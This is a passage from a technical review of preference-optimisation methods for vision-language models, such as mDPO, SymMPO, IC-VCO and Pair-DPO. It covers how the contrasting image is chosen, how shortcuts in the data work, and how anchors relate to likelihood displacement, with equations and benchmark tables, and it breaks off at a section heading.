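Performance fell less with edited images, which fits both explanations. An edited photo is closer to its original, so the partition functions are probably closer too. But the two responses also differ by only a few words, so there is less text preference to correct. A second version of the test kept both images in the prompt and compared the same response under the two instructions. Performance fell again, though by less, and this version also no longer compared different responses.

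A cleaner experiment would keep the image comparison and change only $c$. One run would train a small network to estimate $\beta\log Z$ for each image, and the other would fix that estimate at zero. This would fail with mDPO's crops, because the network could lower the loss by learning to score whole photos high and crops low, without any change to the VLM. Symmetric image pairs would prevent this, because $c$ is added in one comparison and subtracted in the other, so a value that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other.

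### Image comparison without the DPO derivation

One can also defend mDPO's conditional term without any appeal to hidden rewards. Dividing $u$ by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{u}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m',q)}.$$

The first ratio measures how strong the response is as evidence for one image over the other. If the model is four times as likely to write a description for $m$ as for $m'$, and both images were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that the description was written for $m$. The conditional term rewards the model for making this evidence stronger than it was in the reference model. This is a reasonable contrastive objective and needs no partition function, because the model's probabilities sum to one for each image.

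mDPO loses DPO's guarantee that the ideal solution is the same as RLHF's. The conditional term has that guarantee only if $c$ is included. But no annotator compared one response across two images. Wang and colleagues created that label by cropping the photo, so there is no human choice that a hidden reward could explain.

SymMPO and IC-VCO also include terms that the guarantee doesn't cover. Their anchors compare a single reward with a fixed number, so $\beta\log Z(m,q)$ doesn't cancel, and SymMPO's squared margin doesn't come from the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues present these terms as regularisation, and one could describe mDPO's conditional term the same way.

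The better argument for symmetric response pairs is that they train the model to rank responses to a given image and do not reward a preference based only on the text. But they also require a correct response for the second image. When Liu and colleagues used plain black images, which contain nothing to describe, SymMPO lost its advantage over mDPO.

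## Can a model pass the image comparison without reading the relevant content?

An image comparison teaches a model to read the relevant part of a picture only if no easier cue distinguishes the two images. If the rejected image is always the cropped, noisy or edited one, the model can learn to recognise these alterations without checking the detail that makes the response wrong.

### How recognising damage lowers the loss

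Wu and colleagues raised this objection to mDPO when they introduced S-VCO. A crop or a noisy copy has no definite relation to the response, so they argue that a model can learn to reject images that look unrealistic without checking any details in the text.

As with the crop in the earlier street example, a model can lower mDPO's conditional term to 0.049 just by making every detailed description less likely when the image looks damaged. S-VCO's symmetric loss removes this incentive because it treats each image as the correct one in turn. But the loss then needs a correct response for the second image, and no detailed description is correct for a photo obscured by noise.

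Symmetry also doesn't help when the two images differ too much. If $m$ shows the crowded street and $m'$ shows a sleeping cat, the model can match each response to its image by topic. The loss becomes small even though the model never has to detect an umbrella or a truck.

### Crops, noise and random photos

Several researchers have varied the rejected image within one method. Wang and colleagues did this for mDPO with Bunny, and Fu and colleagues for CHiP with LLaVA-1.6. *IRIS* (2026) presents a method that trains LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds, and the table gives its results after the second. *MCM-DPO* (2025) is about writing alt text, the short image descriptions relied on by people who can't see the image. Lower is better in the first three results columns, and higher is better in the last.

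| Rejected image | Wang and colleagues: Object HalBench rate (%) | Fu and colleagues: Object HalBench rate (%) | *IRIS*: AMBER rate (%) | *MCM-DPO*: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | – | 4.9 | 11.3 | 208.0 |
| Crop | 27.0 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 205.2 |
| Black image | – | – | 19.3 | 200.4 |
| Random photo | 40.7 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 194.7 |
| Rotated copy | – | – | – | 191.4 |

Random photos gave poor results in every comparison. Bunny's 40.7% is almost the same as the 40.3% it reached with ordinary DPO and an anchor, without any image comparison. CHiP's 10.9% is close to the 11.0% for ordinary DPO, even though CHiP also has finer text comparisons. On this benchmark, comparing the original with a random photo seems to have added almost nothing, as we would expect if the model can pass the comparison by matching topics.

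Fu and colleagues and *MCM-DPO* both conclude that training works better when the rejected image resembles the original. Rotation is an exception. A photo tilted by 10 to 80 degrees keeps nearly all of its content, but it worked less well as the rejected image than a black image did. This is probably because the description is still true of the tilted photo, so the comparison trains the model to make a correct description less likely. A useful rejected image should resemble the original in everything except the content that makes the response true.

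The size of mDPO's crop matters for the same reason. Wang and colleagues give it as 0–20%, but do not make clear whether the crop keeps or removes that much of the photo. If it keeps at most a fifth, most of what the response describes is gone. If it removes at most a fifth, much of the response may still be true, and the label is often misleading. Feng and colleagues call mDPO's rejected image "completely uninformative", which fits the first reading better, although even a small piece can contain the relevant object.

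Noise gave the best results in all three comparisons that included it, which counts against the view that recognisable damage is the main problem. *IRIS* adds noise up to step 500 of a 1,000-step process. At that step, the standard schedule gives the original photo a weight of about 0.28 and the noise about 0.96, so the damage is obvious. Noise may work well because a noisy photo still shows roughly what kind of scene it is, so comparing it with the clear photo could discourage details that the model would otherwise guess from the scene. But the *IRIS* results don't include coverage, so the model may also have mentioned fewer objects.

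### Choosing what to hide

Feng and colleagues try to remove the important content without locating it. Their method, PEA-DPO, makes several copies of a photo and hides a random part of each, keeping the total hidden area the same. It then picks the copy with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original, on the assumption that this copy has lost the most important content.

This makes the rejected image more relevant, but a mask still distinguishes every rejected image from the originals. Feng and colleagues argue that their objective provably reduces insensitivity to the image. In their derivation, the effect of the image on the preference between two responses is the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's. They focus on the chosen response because raising its probability for the original is the more direct goal. But this leaves the same gap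 as mDPO, since a model that recognises masks can make both responses less likely by the same amount when it sees one.

Wu and colleagues instead select pairs of complete images for S-VCO's dataset, MVC. They keep a pair only if its similarity score is above 0.7 with a CLIP-type encoder and below 0.5 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They aim to find pairs with a clear visual difference that a VLM is likely to miss. Most of the second images come from generators or editing tools, so they may still have a recognisable style, which is one reason S-VCO uses a symmetric loss.

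### Editing one fact in a photo

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, which introduced IC-VCO, also describes a way to change a photo as little as possible. Each sample starts with a photo, a question, a chosen response and a rejected one.

1. A VLM called QwenVL-Plus plans one change to the photo. Usually the change makes a false detail in the rejected response true. If there is no suitable detail, the change contradicts something in the chosen response.
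2. The same VLM rewrites the chosen response to describe the planned photo, changing only the necessary words.
3. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, makes the change and is meant to leave everything else alone.
4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result. It corrects small errors in the new response, and the pipeline discards samples with failed edits or unwanted changes.

In the photo of the crowded street, the editor could add the truck that the rejected response wrongly mentions. The new response would be the chosen description with a truck added. Each photo would have its own correct description, so the sample would suit a symmetric loss. The two descriptions would also be similar in length and style.

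The pipeline produced 19,453 samples from about 21,400 originals. Of these, 10,632 change an attribute such as colour, 7,993 change whether something exists, and only 828 change a relation. Editing one image took about 14 seconds on one GPU, or around 83 hours for the whole set.

The edited photos had an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 to their originals, compared with 72.88 for images generated from text. The generated images score lower because a text-to-image generator usually changes the background, lighting and style as well as the fact in question. But CLIP can represent visibly different photos as nearly the same, so a high score doesn't rule out small traces of editing.

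Such traces could extend beyond the edited object, because the pipeline resizes the whole photo to fit the editor and resizes the result afterwards, while the original isn't resized. *Can We Model the Artifacts Explicitly?* (2026), a paper on locating manipulated parts of images, trains a network to detect the traces that editing leaves. The paper matches the content of its comparison images so that the network can't rely on differences in subject matter. A VLM's image encoder learned to match pictures with captions, so it may be much less sensitive to these traces than this network.

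A symmetric loss stops the model from gaining by always rejecting edited photos, but it leaves a subtler shortcut. The edited photo is always paired with the rewritten response, so a model that can recognise both can match them without reading the scene. The rewriting may provide a cue, because many edits add or change something that the rejected response got wrong, and such errors are often what a language prior would suggest. A model could then learn that edited photos go with the more predictable description. No experiment appears to have tested for this. One precaution would be to run the original photo through the editor too, with an instruction to change nothing.

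During training, IC-VCO ranked the edited pairs correctly less often than the synthetic ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the edited pairs require finer visual discrimination. That is plausible, but the accuracy could also be lower because the responses in an edited pair differ by only a few words, and because some failed edits may have passed the automatic check.

### Do better pairs do most of the work?

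The same researchers used six methods to train two VLMs on synthetic and edited samples. The table shows the average over five benchmarks, first for synthetic samples and then for edited ones.

| Training | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.46 | 59.14 |
| DPO | 64.97 → 66.08 | 60.32 → 60.40 |
| V-DPO | 65.08 → 66.31 | 60.15 → 60.38 |
| mDPO | 65.70 → 66.24 | 61.64 → 62.02 |
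| SymMPO variant | 65.88 → 66.13 | 61.50 → 62.11 |
| S-VCO | 66.00 → 66.34 | 60.81 → 61.41 |
| IC-VCO | 66.26 → 66.82 | 62.83 → 63.35 |

Edited samples helped every method on both models. On LLaVA-OneVision, they also made the choice of method much less important. The gap between the best and worst methods other than IC-VCO shrank from 1.03 points to 0.26, and plain DPO came within 0.16 points of mDPO. DPO on edited samples achieved about 83% of IC-VCO's improvement.

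The results on the other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, don't support this conclusion. Edited samples raised DPO's score by only 0.08 points, and DPO achieved about 30% of IC-VCO's improvement. The gap among the other five methods grew slightly, from 1.49 points to 1.73.

DPO again trained on both halves of each symmetric sample, so a preference based on the text alone could not lower its total loss. This result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO would perform on ordinary response pairs, where the same text is always preferred.

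There is also no separate score for the fine-tuned model that every method started from, so some of the improvement in the table may come from that fine-tuning. With edited samples, every method could concentrate its loss on the words that differ between the two responses. Removing this focus from IC-VCO lowered its score on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave from 63.35 to 63.10, so the focus may explain part of the advantage of edited samples.

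The improvement was uneven across benchmarks. On LLaVA-OneVision, DPO's whole gain of 1.11 points from edited samples came from HallusionBench, and the other four benchmarks together changed very little. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, IC-VCO's accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 75.56% with synthetic samples to 70.47% with edited ones, below the untrained model's 74.51%. The researchers suggest that the small number of relation edits may be partly responsible. Better pairs may therefore mainly improve the kinds of discrimination that the edits cover.

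### Real slides with opposite findings

Editing is much harder in pathology because a finding such as necrosis has no simple outline to erase. Zhang and colleagues therefore train Pair-DPO on pairs of real slides that share a cancer type and hospital but have opposite findings.

Using the same hospital matters because a simple classifier can identify the source hospital from the features of CONCH, the model's image encoder, with an average AUROC of 0.955 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If one hospital treated more patients with advanced cancer, a model could learn to treat that hospital's staining as a sign of necrosis.

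Let $y$ be the correct answer for slide $m$ and $y'$ the correct answer for slide $m'$. Pair-DPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y)-\hat r(m',q,y)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y')-\hat r(m,q,y')\big).$$

"Present" should become more likely for the slide with necrosis than for the one without it, and "absent" should become more likely for the slide without necrosis than for the one with it. This objective is close to S-VCO without its no-image baseline. It also compares rewards across images, so the partition function does not cancel.

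A model cannot lower the loss by recognising features that the two slides share, but it can do so by recognising differences that tend to accompany the finding. If tumours with necrosis are usually of a higher grade, for example, the model can recognise the grade instead of the necrosis. Directional accuracy would not reveal this, because the grade usually predicts the correct answer. The model would still be using the tissue in the image, but it could fail on a high-grade tumour without necrosis.

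Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on CleanSlide's training questions and then continued training it for 2,000 steps in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning used cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the correct answer. Two runs added a loss on pairs, either Pair-DPO or a version of mDPO, at 26% of the steps, and two others trained on pairs alone. Their version of mDPO removes the tiles related to the pathology instead of cropping the image. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

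| Training | Paired sensitivity | Directional accuracy (%) | Evidence-weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.072 [0.067–0.080] | 59.1 [51.9–66.1] | 12.70 [9.91–15.49] |
| Cross-entropy | 0.084 [0.080–0.088] | 60.5 [55.4–66.4] | 12.55 [9.70–14.80] |
| Cross-entropy and mDPO | 0.090 [0.085–0.096] | 60.7 [54.5–67.0] | 13.94 [10.98–16.91] |
| Cross-entropy and Pair-DPO | 0.108 [0.102–0.114] | 65.5 [60.8–70.2] | 15.29 [12.38–18.21] |
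| mDPO pairs only | 0.067 [0.062–0.073] | 57.7 [50.0–65.1] | 13.88 [11.13–16.63] |
| Pair-DPO pairs only | 0.190 [0.180–0.202] | 64.8 [61.2–68.4] | 16.69 [13.96–19.43] |

Training only on real pairs more than doubled the model's sensitivity to a change of slide, while training only on slides with missing tiles barely changed it, from 0.072 to 0.067. Zhang and colleagues think the mDPO model learned to recognise the artefacts left by removing tiles, and that training on these pairs alone strengthened this shortcut. The result fits their explanation, but the drop in sensitivity is small. One could test the explanation directly by checking whether the model's loss on slides with missing tiles fell while its sensitivity to real findings stayed the same.

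The two methods differ in more than artefacts. Pair-DPO uses a second slide with a known answer and trains in both directions, while mDPO does neither. Pair-DPO also trains on the same kind of pair used to measure paired sensitivity, although the patients and hospitals are different. Its advantage on this measure is therefore less surprising than a similar gain on another task would be.

Pair-DPO had the highest evidence-weighted accuracy, but the intervals for all six rows overlap. The methods could still differ, since they were tested on the same questions and comparing them directly on those questions could be more precise. Directional accuracy also improved, again with overlapping intervals.

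PairSlide, the finished model, was trained with cross-entropy and Pair-DPO. It scored 15.29% against SlideChat's 2.81%, but the starting model already scored 12.70% before training on any pair loss, so most of PairSlide's lead comes from the earlier fine-tuning and the model's design. Adding the slide raised PairSlide's accuracy from 57.76% to 67.35%. On the BCNB collection, which comes from outside the archive, PairSlide was more accurate than EAGLE (58.98% against 55.64%), but EAGLE had slightly higher evidence-weighted accuracy.

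### Real pairs of everyday photos

NaturalBench can be used for Pair-DPO as is, because each question comes with two real photos that have different correct answers. Zhang and colleagues trained eight VLMs on 1,886 such pairs and tested them on 1,182 pairs whose photos did not appear in training. The table shows each model's results before training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after Pair-DPO with the same total number of updates.

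| Model | Group accuracy (%) | Paired sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4 → 18.4 → 21.0 | 0.430 → 0.728 → 0.908 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 14.5 → 24.1 → 28.4 | 0.710 → 0.895 → 1.062 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 18.5 → 23.5 → 25.6 | 0.737 → 0.820 → 0.918 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.6 → 32.9 → 34.3 | 0.888 → 1.053 → 1.115 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3 → 32.4 → 33.2 | 0.983 → 1.074 → 1.222 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 28.7 → 37.6 → 37.8 | 1.140 → 1.176 → 1.247 |
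| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3 → 38.9 → 39.8 | 1.129 → 1.184 → 1.277 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31.1 → 37.4 → 37.4 | 1.081 → 1.135 → 1.241 |

Averaged over the eight models, ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs produced about 84% of the total gain in group accuracy. This is stronger evidence for the importance of the data than the results with edited photos, because here the fine-tuned models were scored separately. Each question appears with both photos, so a model that ignores the photos can get only half the answers right, whatever loss it trains on. Some of the gain may still come from correcting a tendency to answer "yes", which had lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on this benchmark.

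Pair-DPO increased sensitivity by a further 6% to 25%, but it raised group accuracy by at most 4.3 points, and its group accuracy intervals overlap with those of the other trained versions. Greater confidence could explain part of this difference. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 for each photo in a yes/no pair, its paired sensitivity is 0.4. If the probability rises to 0.9, the sensitivity rises to 1.6, even though the answers don't change.

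Zhang and colleagues also tried other image comparisons on the same data. The one that generally performed worst used a similar photo found by retrieval, without checking that the photo had a different answer. Training with it gave lower group accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on seven of the eight models. As with the tilted photos, the response may still be correct for the rejected image.

### Which image to use

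The choice of contrasting image depends partly on what developers can obtain for their data. Each kind of image gives the model a different way to pass the comparison without reading the relevant fact.

| Contrasting image | What the model could use instead | Where developers can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, cropped, masked or black copy | Visible damage | From any photo at almost no cost, but usually without a correct response of its own |
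| Random photo | A different topic | From any image collection |
| Similar photo found by retrieval | Other differences in the scene | From a large collection, with a check that the response no longer fits |
| Image generated from text | The generator's style or a changed background | From a description of the desired scene |
| Edited photo | Traces of editing | From photos in which an editor can change one fact cleanly |
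| Real image with the opposite answer | Features that often accompany the fact | From records or human labels that give the answer for both images |

Real pairs contain the fewest artificial shortcuts, but they are the hardest to find. In pathology, hospitals already produce the necessary reports, but paired sensitivity was still rising when Zhang and colleagues ran out of training pairs, so the supply of pairs limited the result. For everyday photos, edited images may be a good compromise when nobody has collected real pairs with different answers.

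Before preference training, developers could check for these shortcuts by training a small classifier to pick out the rejected or altered image without the question or either response. This is similar to using a text-only reward model to find cues in the responses. If the classifier succeeds on new pairs, the images contain a cue that doesn't depend on the text. High accuracy would be especially worrying for a one-sided loss like mDPO's, since the VLM could use the same cue to pass the comparison. Chance accuracy would mean that the classifier found no such cue, but the VLM might still match topics or rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer.

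## Why does the preferred answer become less likely, and do anchors prevent it?

DPO rewards a model only for widening the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so a model can satisfy it while becoming less likely to write the preferred one. mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO all include an anchor to prevent this, and most of their benchmark results get worse without it. There is much less direct evidence that DPO makes the preferred response less likely in VLMs. An anchor alone also doesn't make a model use the image.

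### How both responses can fall

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. Suppose that after training on the crowded street photo, the chosen description has lost 20 nats and the rejected one 60. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards are −2 and −6, so the margin is 4 and the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(4)=\log(1+e^{-4})\approx 0.018.$$

Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on pathology slides that an equal shift in both log-likelihoods doesn't change the DPO loss. If the chosen description had gained 20 nats and the rejected one had lost 20, the rewards would be 2 and −2 and the loss would be the same. Spread over 100 tokens, a drop of 20 nats makes each token only about 18% less likely.

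This drop is common in text models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses on a test set fell after DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

The loss allows the chosen response to become less likely, even though each update pushes its probability up and the rejected response's probability down. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on a single pair had both effects. The update also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, and the paper suggests that such spillover between responses may cause the later drop.

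The two responses in a pair can also interfere with each other because they share the model's parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. After a small update with learning rate $\eta$, the chosen response's log-probability changes by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

The first term in the brackets directly raises the chosen response's likelihood, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected response's likelihood. The chosen response becomes less likely if the second term is larger. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer.

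### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities sum to one, so if both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely, others must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen responses' average log-probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

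In their simplest experiment, they trained text models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the words that gained notably were variants such as lower-case "yes".

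The geometry of word vectors can explain how "Yes" gains. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the word's vector and a vector for the text so far. Suppose the word vectors are

$$\text{No}=(1,1),\qquad \text{Never}=(2,0),\qquad \text{Yes}=(-1,1),$$

where the first number stands for negation. If DPO changes only the text vector, it moves it in the direction $\text{No}-\text{Never}=(-1,1)$. The scores then change in proportion to 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained most. If "Yes" was already more likely than "Never", the probability of "No" falls.

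For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as the condition on the gradients. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, a text preference dataset, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, and the groups differed in CHES score. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

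The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training often made one refusal less likely in order to favour another. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

They also note that DPO often improves general performance, so displacement may often be benign. In the street photo example, the lost probability could go to a description that mentions neither an umbrella nor traffic, which would be better than both responses. It could also go to a description that invents something else typical of a street. The DPO loss does not distinguish between these outcomes.

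### DPO-Positive and near-identical responses

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to stop the chosen response from falling below its starting probability. It subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(M-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big),$$

where $\hat r_w$ is the chosen response's implicit reward. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used weights from 5 to 500.

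In the example with rewards of −2 and −6, a weight of 5 gives a penalty of 10 and raises the loss from 0.018 to about 6.0. But the model can bring the loss back to 0.018 by lowering the rejected reward from −6 to −16, without making the chosen response more likely. Cho and colleagues make this criticism in general terms, arguing that the rejected response still dominates the loss. A larger weight makes it harder to offset the penalty this way, since at 50 the rejected reward would have to fall to −106.

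Pal and colleagues linked the drop to pairs with a small edit distance. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a language model trained with DPO-Positive, also states that the method helps most on such pairs. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation on UltraFeedback and found that edit distance did not predict the drop. In nearly all the groups they selected by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely on average. UltraFeedback may contain few pairs that differ by only a word or two, so both findings could be right.

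The disagreement matters for VLMs because using near-identical responses is one of the main remedies for text-only cues. Suppose the preferred response is "The hydrant has a yellow cap on top" and the rejected one is the same sentence with "red". The gradients for the words before the colour cancel exactly. After the colour, DPO raises the probability of "cap on top" following "yellow" and lowers it following "red". Because the two contexts are so similar, lowering the probability after "red" can also lower it after "yellow", even though the preferred sentence describes the photo correctly. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct responses, which could bring back the wording differences that careful editing removes.

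### What happens in vision-language models

Wang and colleagues report that the chosen response often becomes less likely during multimodal DPO, but give no measurements. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the implicit rewards while training InternVL3 models on about 320,000 preference pairs from a private dataset. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first, then fell noticeably after step 1,000. It ended at about +2, and the rejected reward ended at about −25.

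They call this "Visual Anchor Collapse" and say that the probabilities of both responses collapse. But with their $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward of +2 means that the average log-probability of the chosen responses was still 20 nats higher than before training. This average had lost part of an earlier gain, so this is not displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense, although some individual responses may have become less likely than they were before training.

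Their method, Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization (ACPO), keeps more of the gain by weakening the push on the rejected response once the margin is large enough. It replaces the margin in the loss with

$$\hat r_w-\alpha\,\hat r_l,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\hat r_w-\tau}{\hat r_l}\ \text{ limited to between 0 and 1},$$

and treats $\alpha$ as a fixed number during each update. The target $\tau$ is 0.1 times the combined length of the two responses, or 20 for two responses of 100 tokens. When the rejected reward is negative, $\alpha$ stays at 1 until the margin exceeds the target, so up to that point the method is the same as DPO. In the example with a margin of 4, it would not yet protect the chosen response. In Huang and colleagues' runs the margins were much larger, and the chosen reward settled near +10.

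On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a photo, DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 88.48 to 86.89, while ACPO raised it to 89.22. Huang and colleagues argue that falling likelihoods make a model rely less on the image and more on its language prior. The POPE results are consistent with this, but the average chosen response never became less likely than it was at the start, so something else may have caused the lower DPO score. Huang and colleagues also found that the ACPO model kept more attention on the image than the DPO model as its answers grew longer, but attention measurements don't establish how much the image affected the answers.

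### The anchor and its gradient

The gradient of mDPO's anchor loss, $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-c)$, is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\beta\,\sigma(c-\hat r_w)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q).$$

With the default $c=0$ and a chosen reward of −2, the anchor loss is $\log(1+e^{2})$, or about 2.13, while the DPO loss on the same pair is 0.018. The weight in the anchor's gradient is 0.88, compared with 0.018 for DPO, so the anchor pushes the chosen response's likelihood up about 49 times as hard. The model also cannot reduce the anchor loss by making the rejected response less likely, as it can with DPO-Positive.

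The anchor pushes the chosen reward upwards but does not force it to be positive, contrary to Wang and colleagues' description. Its loss has no threshold at zero. At a reward of 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. At +2, the loss is 0.127 and the anchor still pushes gently upwards. The chosen reward can remain negative if updates on the rejected response or on other pairs pull it down strongly enough.

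### Does the anchor improve results?

Adding the anchor to DPO without the conditional term raised Bunny's MMHalBench score only from 2.28 to 2.36. Wang and colleagues also tried adding more anchors to full mDPO, first one that pushes the rejected response's reward below zero, then one that does the same for the chosen response when it is paired with the cropped image.

| Anchored rewards | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench rate (%) | Object HalBench rate (%) |
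|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response only | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |
| Chosen and rejected responses | 2.98 | 39 | 29.3 |
| Both responses and the cropped image | 2.85 | 40 | 34.7 |

The extra anchors made little difference on MMHalBench, but with all three anchors the model hallucinated in about 23 more of the 300 descriptions on Object HalBench. One possible reason is that making the rejected response even less likely also makes the wording it shares with the chosen response less likely. The anchor on the cropped image may also teach the model to avoid detailed descriptions whenever an image looks damaged.

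The anchor had a larger effect in IC-VCO, the method that shows the model both images at once. Removing it lowered the overall score from 63.35 to 61.15, while removing any other tested component lowered it by at most 0.66 points. Without the anchor, the average on CRPE, which tests objects and their relations, fell by 3.6 points, but the average on HallusionBench fell by only 0.3, and accuracy on AMBER's relation questions rose from 70.47% to 73.56%.

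The table compares this run with the other methods, using results from *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave trained on edited photos. The middle columns give accuracy on AMBER's attribute questions and CRPE's existence questions.

| Training | AMBER attributes (%) | CRPE existence (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.97 | 92.01 | 59.14 |
| DPO | 78.16 | 89.35 | 60.40 |
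| IC-VCO without anchor | 77.81 | 89.83 | 61.15 |
| mDPO | 80.31 | 92.27 | 62.02 |
| SymMPO variant | 80.39 | 92.47 | 62.11 |
| IC-VCO | 82.24 | 94.15 | 63.35 |

Without its anchor, IC-VCO scored below the untrained model on both question types, much as DPO did, and its overall score dropped below those of mDPO and the SymMPO variant. The three methods with anchors stayed above the untrained model on both types. On this model, the anchor may therefore account for more of the difference between methods than the way they compare images. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since DPO scored above the untrained model on both question types with LLaVA-OneVision.

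SymMPO's results are mixed too. When Liu and colleagues removed the anchor, the model's MMHalBench score fell from 2.89 to 2.39 and its hallucination rate rose from 42.7% to 59.4%, which means it hallucinated on about 16 more questions. But its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.2% on MMStar, whose questions were chosen because they seem to need the image.

All of these comparisons use benchmark scores, so they don't establish that the anchor helps by stopping the chosen responses from becoming less likely. The anchor also gives the model extra training on good answers, which could help even if the chosen responses had not become less likely.

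### Anchors compared with supervised training

Another common remedy is to add ordinary supervised training on the chosen response, with a weight $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-a\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q).$$

This term's gradient points in the same direction as the anchor's, but the anchor's weight shrinks as the chosen response rises above its starting probability, while the supervised term's weight stays fixed. The table shows how strongly each term pushes up the chosen response's log-probability when $\beta=0.1$ and $a=1$.

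| Chosen and rejected rewards | DPO | Anchor | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| −2 and −6 | 0.0018 | 0.088 | 1 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.0018 | 0.012 | 1 |

Cho and colleagues argue that with these common settings the supervised term dominates, which can cause overfitting and pull the model far from the reference model. In their example with a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 were too small to fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 distorted the training. The right weight also depends on whether developers sum the supervised loss over tokens or average it, because averaging makes its gradient 100 times smaller for a 100-token response.

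Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method for text models, limits how much the loss can fall when the rejected response becomes less likely. It replaces the model's probability for that response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. If each has half the weight, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss only as much as halving it would under DPO. Unlike an anchor, Bounded-DPO then guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen response. They prove that, for a single pair, this response keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

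Changing the data may work better than changing the loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more.

### An anchor does not require the image

Likelihood displacement and neglect of the image can each occur without the other. The table gives the rewards that two possible models assign to the umbrella description and the traffic description, in that order, for the crowded street photo $m$ and the second photo $m'$, which shows traffic and no umbrella.

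| What the model learned | Rewards for $m$ | Rewards for $m'$ | DPO loss for $m$ | Anchor loss for $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To favour the umbrella text | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 0.049 | 0.127 |
| To match text to image | −2 and −6 | −6 and −2 | 0.018 | 2.127 |

The first model has a low loss on both terms without using the image, because it makes the umbrella description more likely for every photo. The second model's preference reverses correctly when the photo changes, but the anchor penalises it heavily because the chosen description has become less likely.

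Anchoring a correct response for each image, as SymMPO and IC-VCO do, doesn't stop a model from ignoring the image. The model can lower both anchor losses by making both descriptions more likely for both photos. It can learn which description fits which photo only from the comparison terms.

### When raising the chosen response does harm

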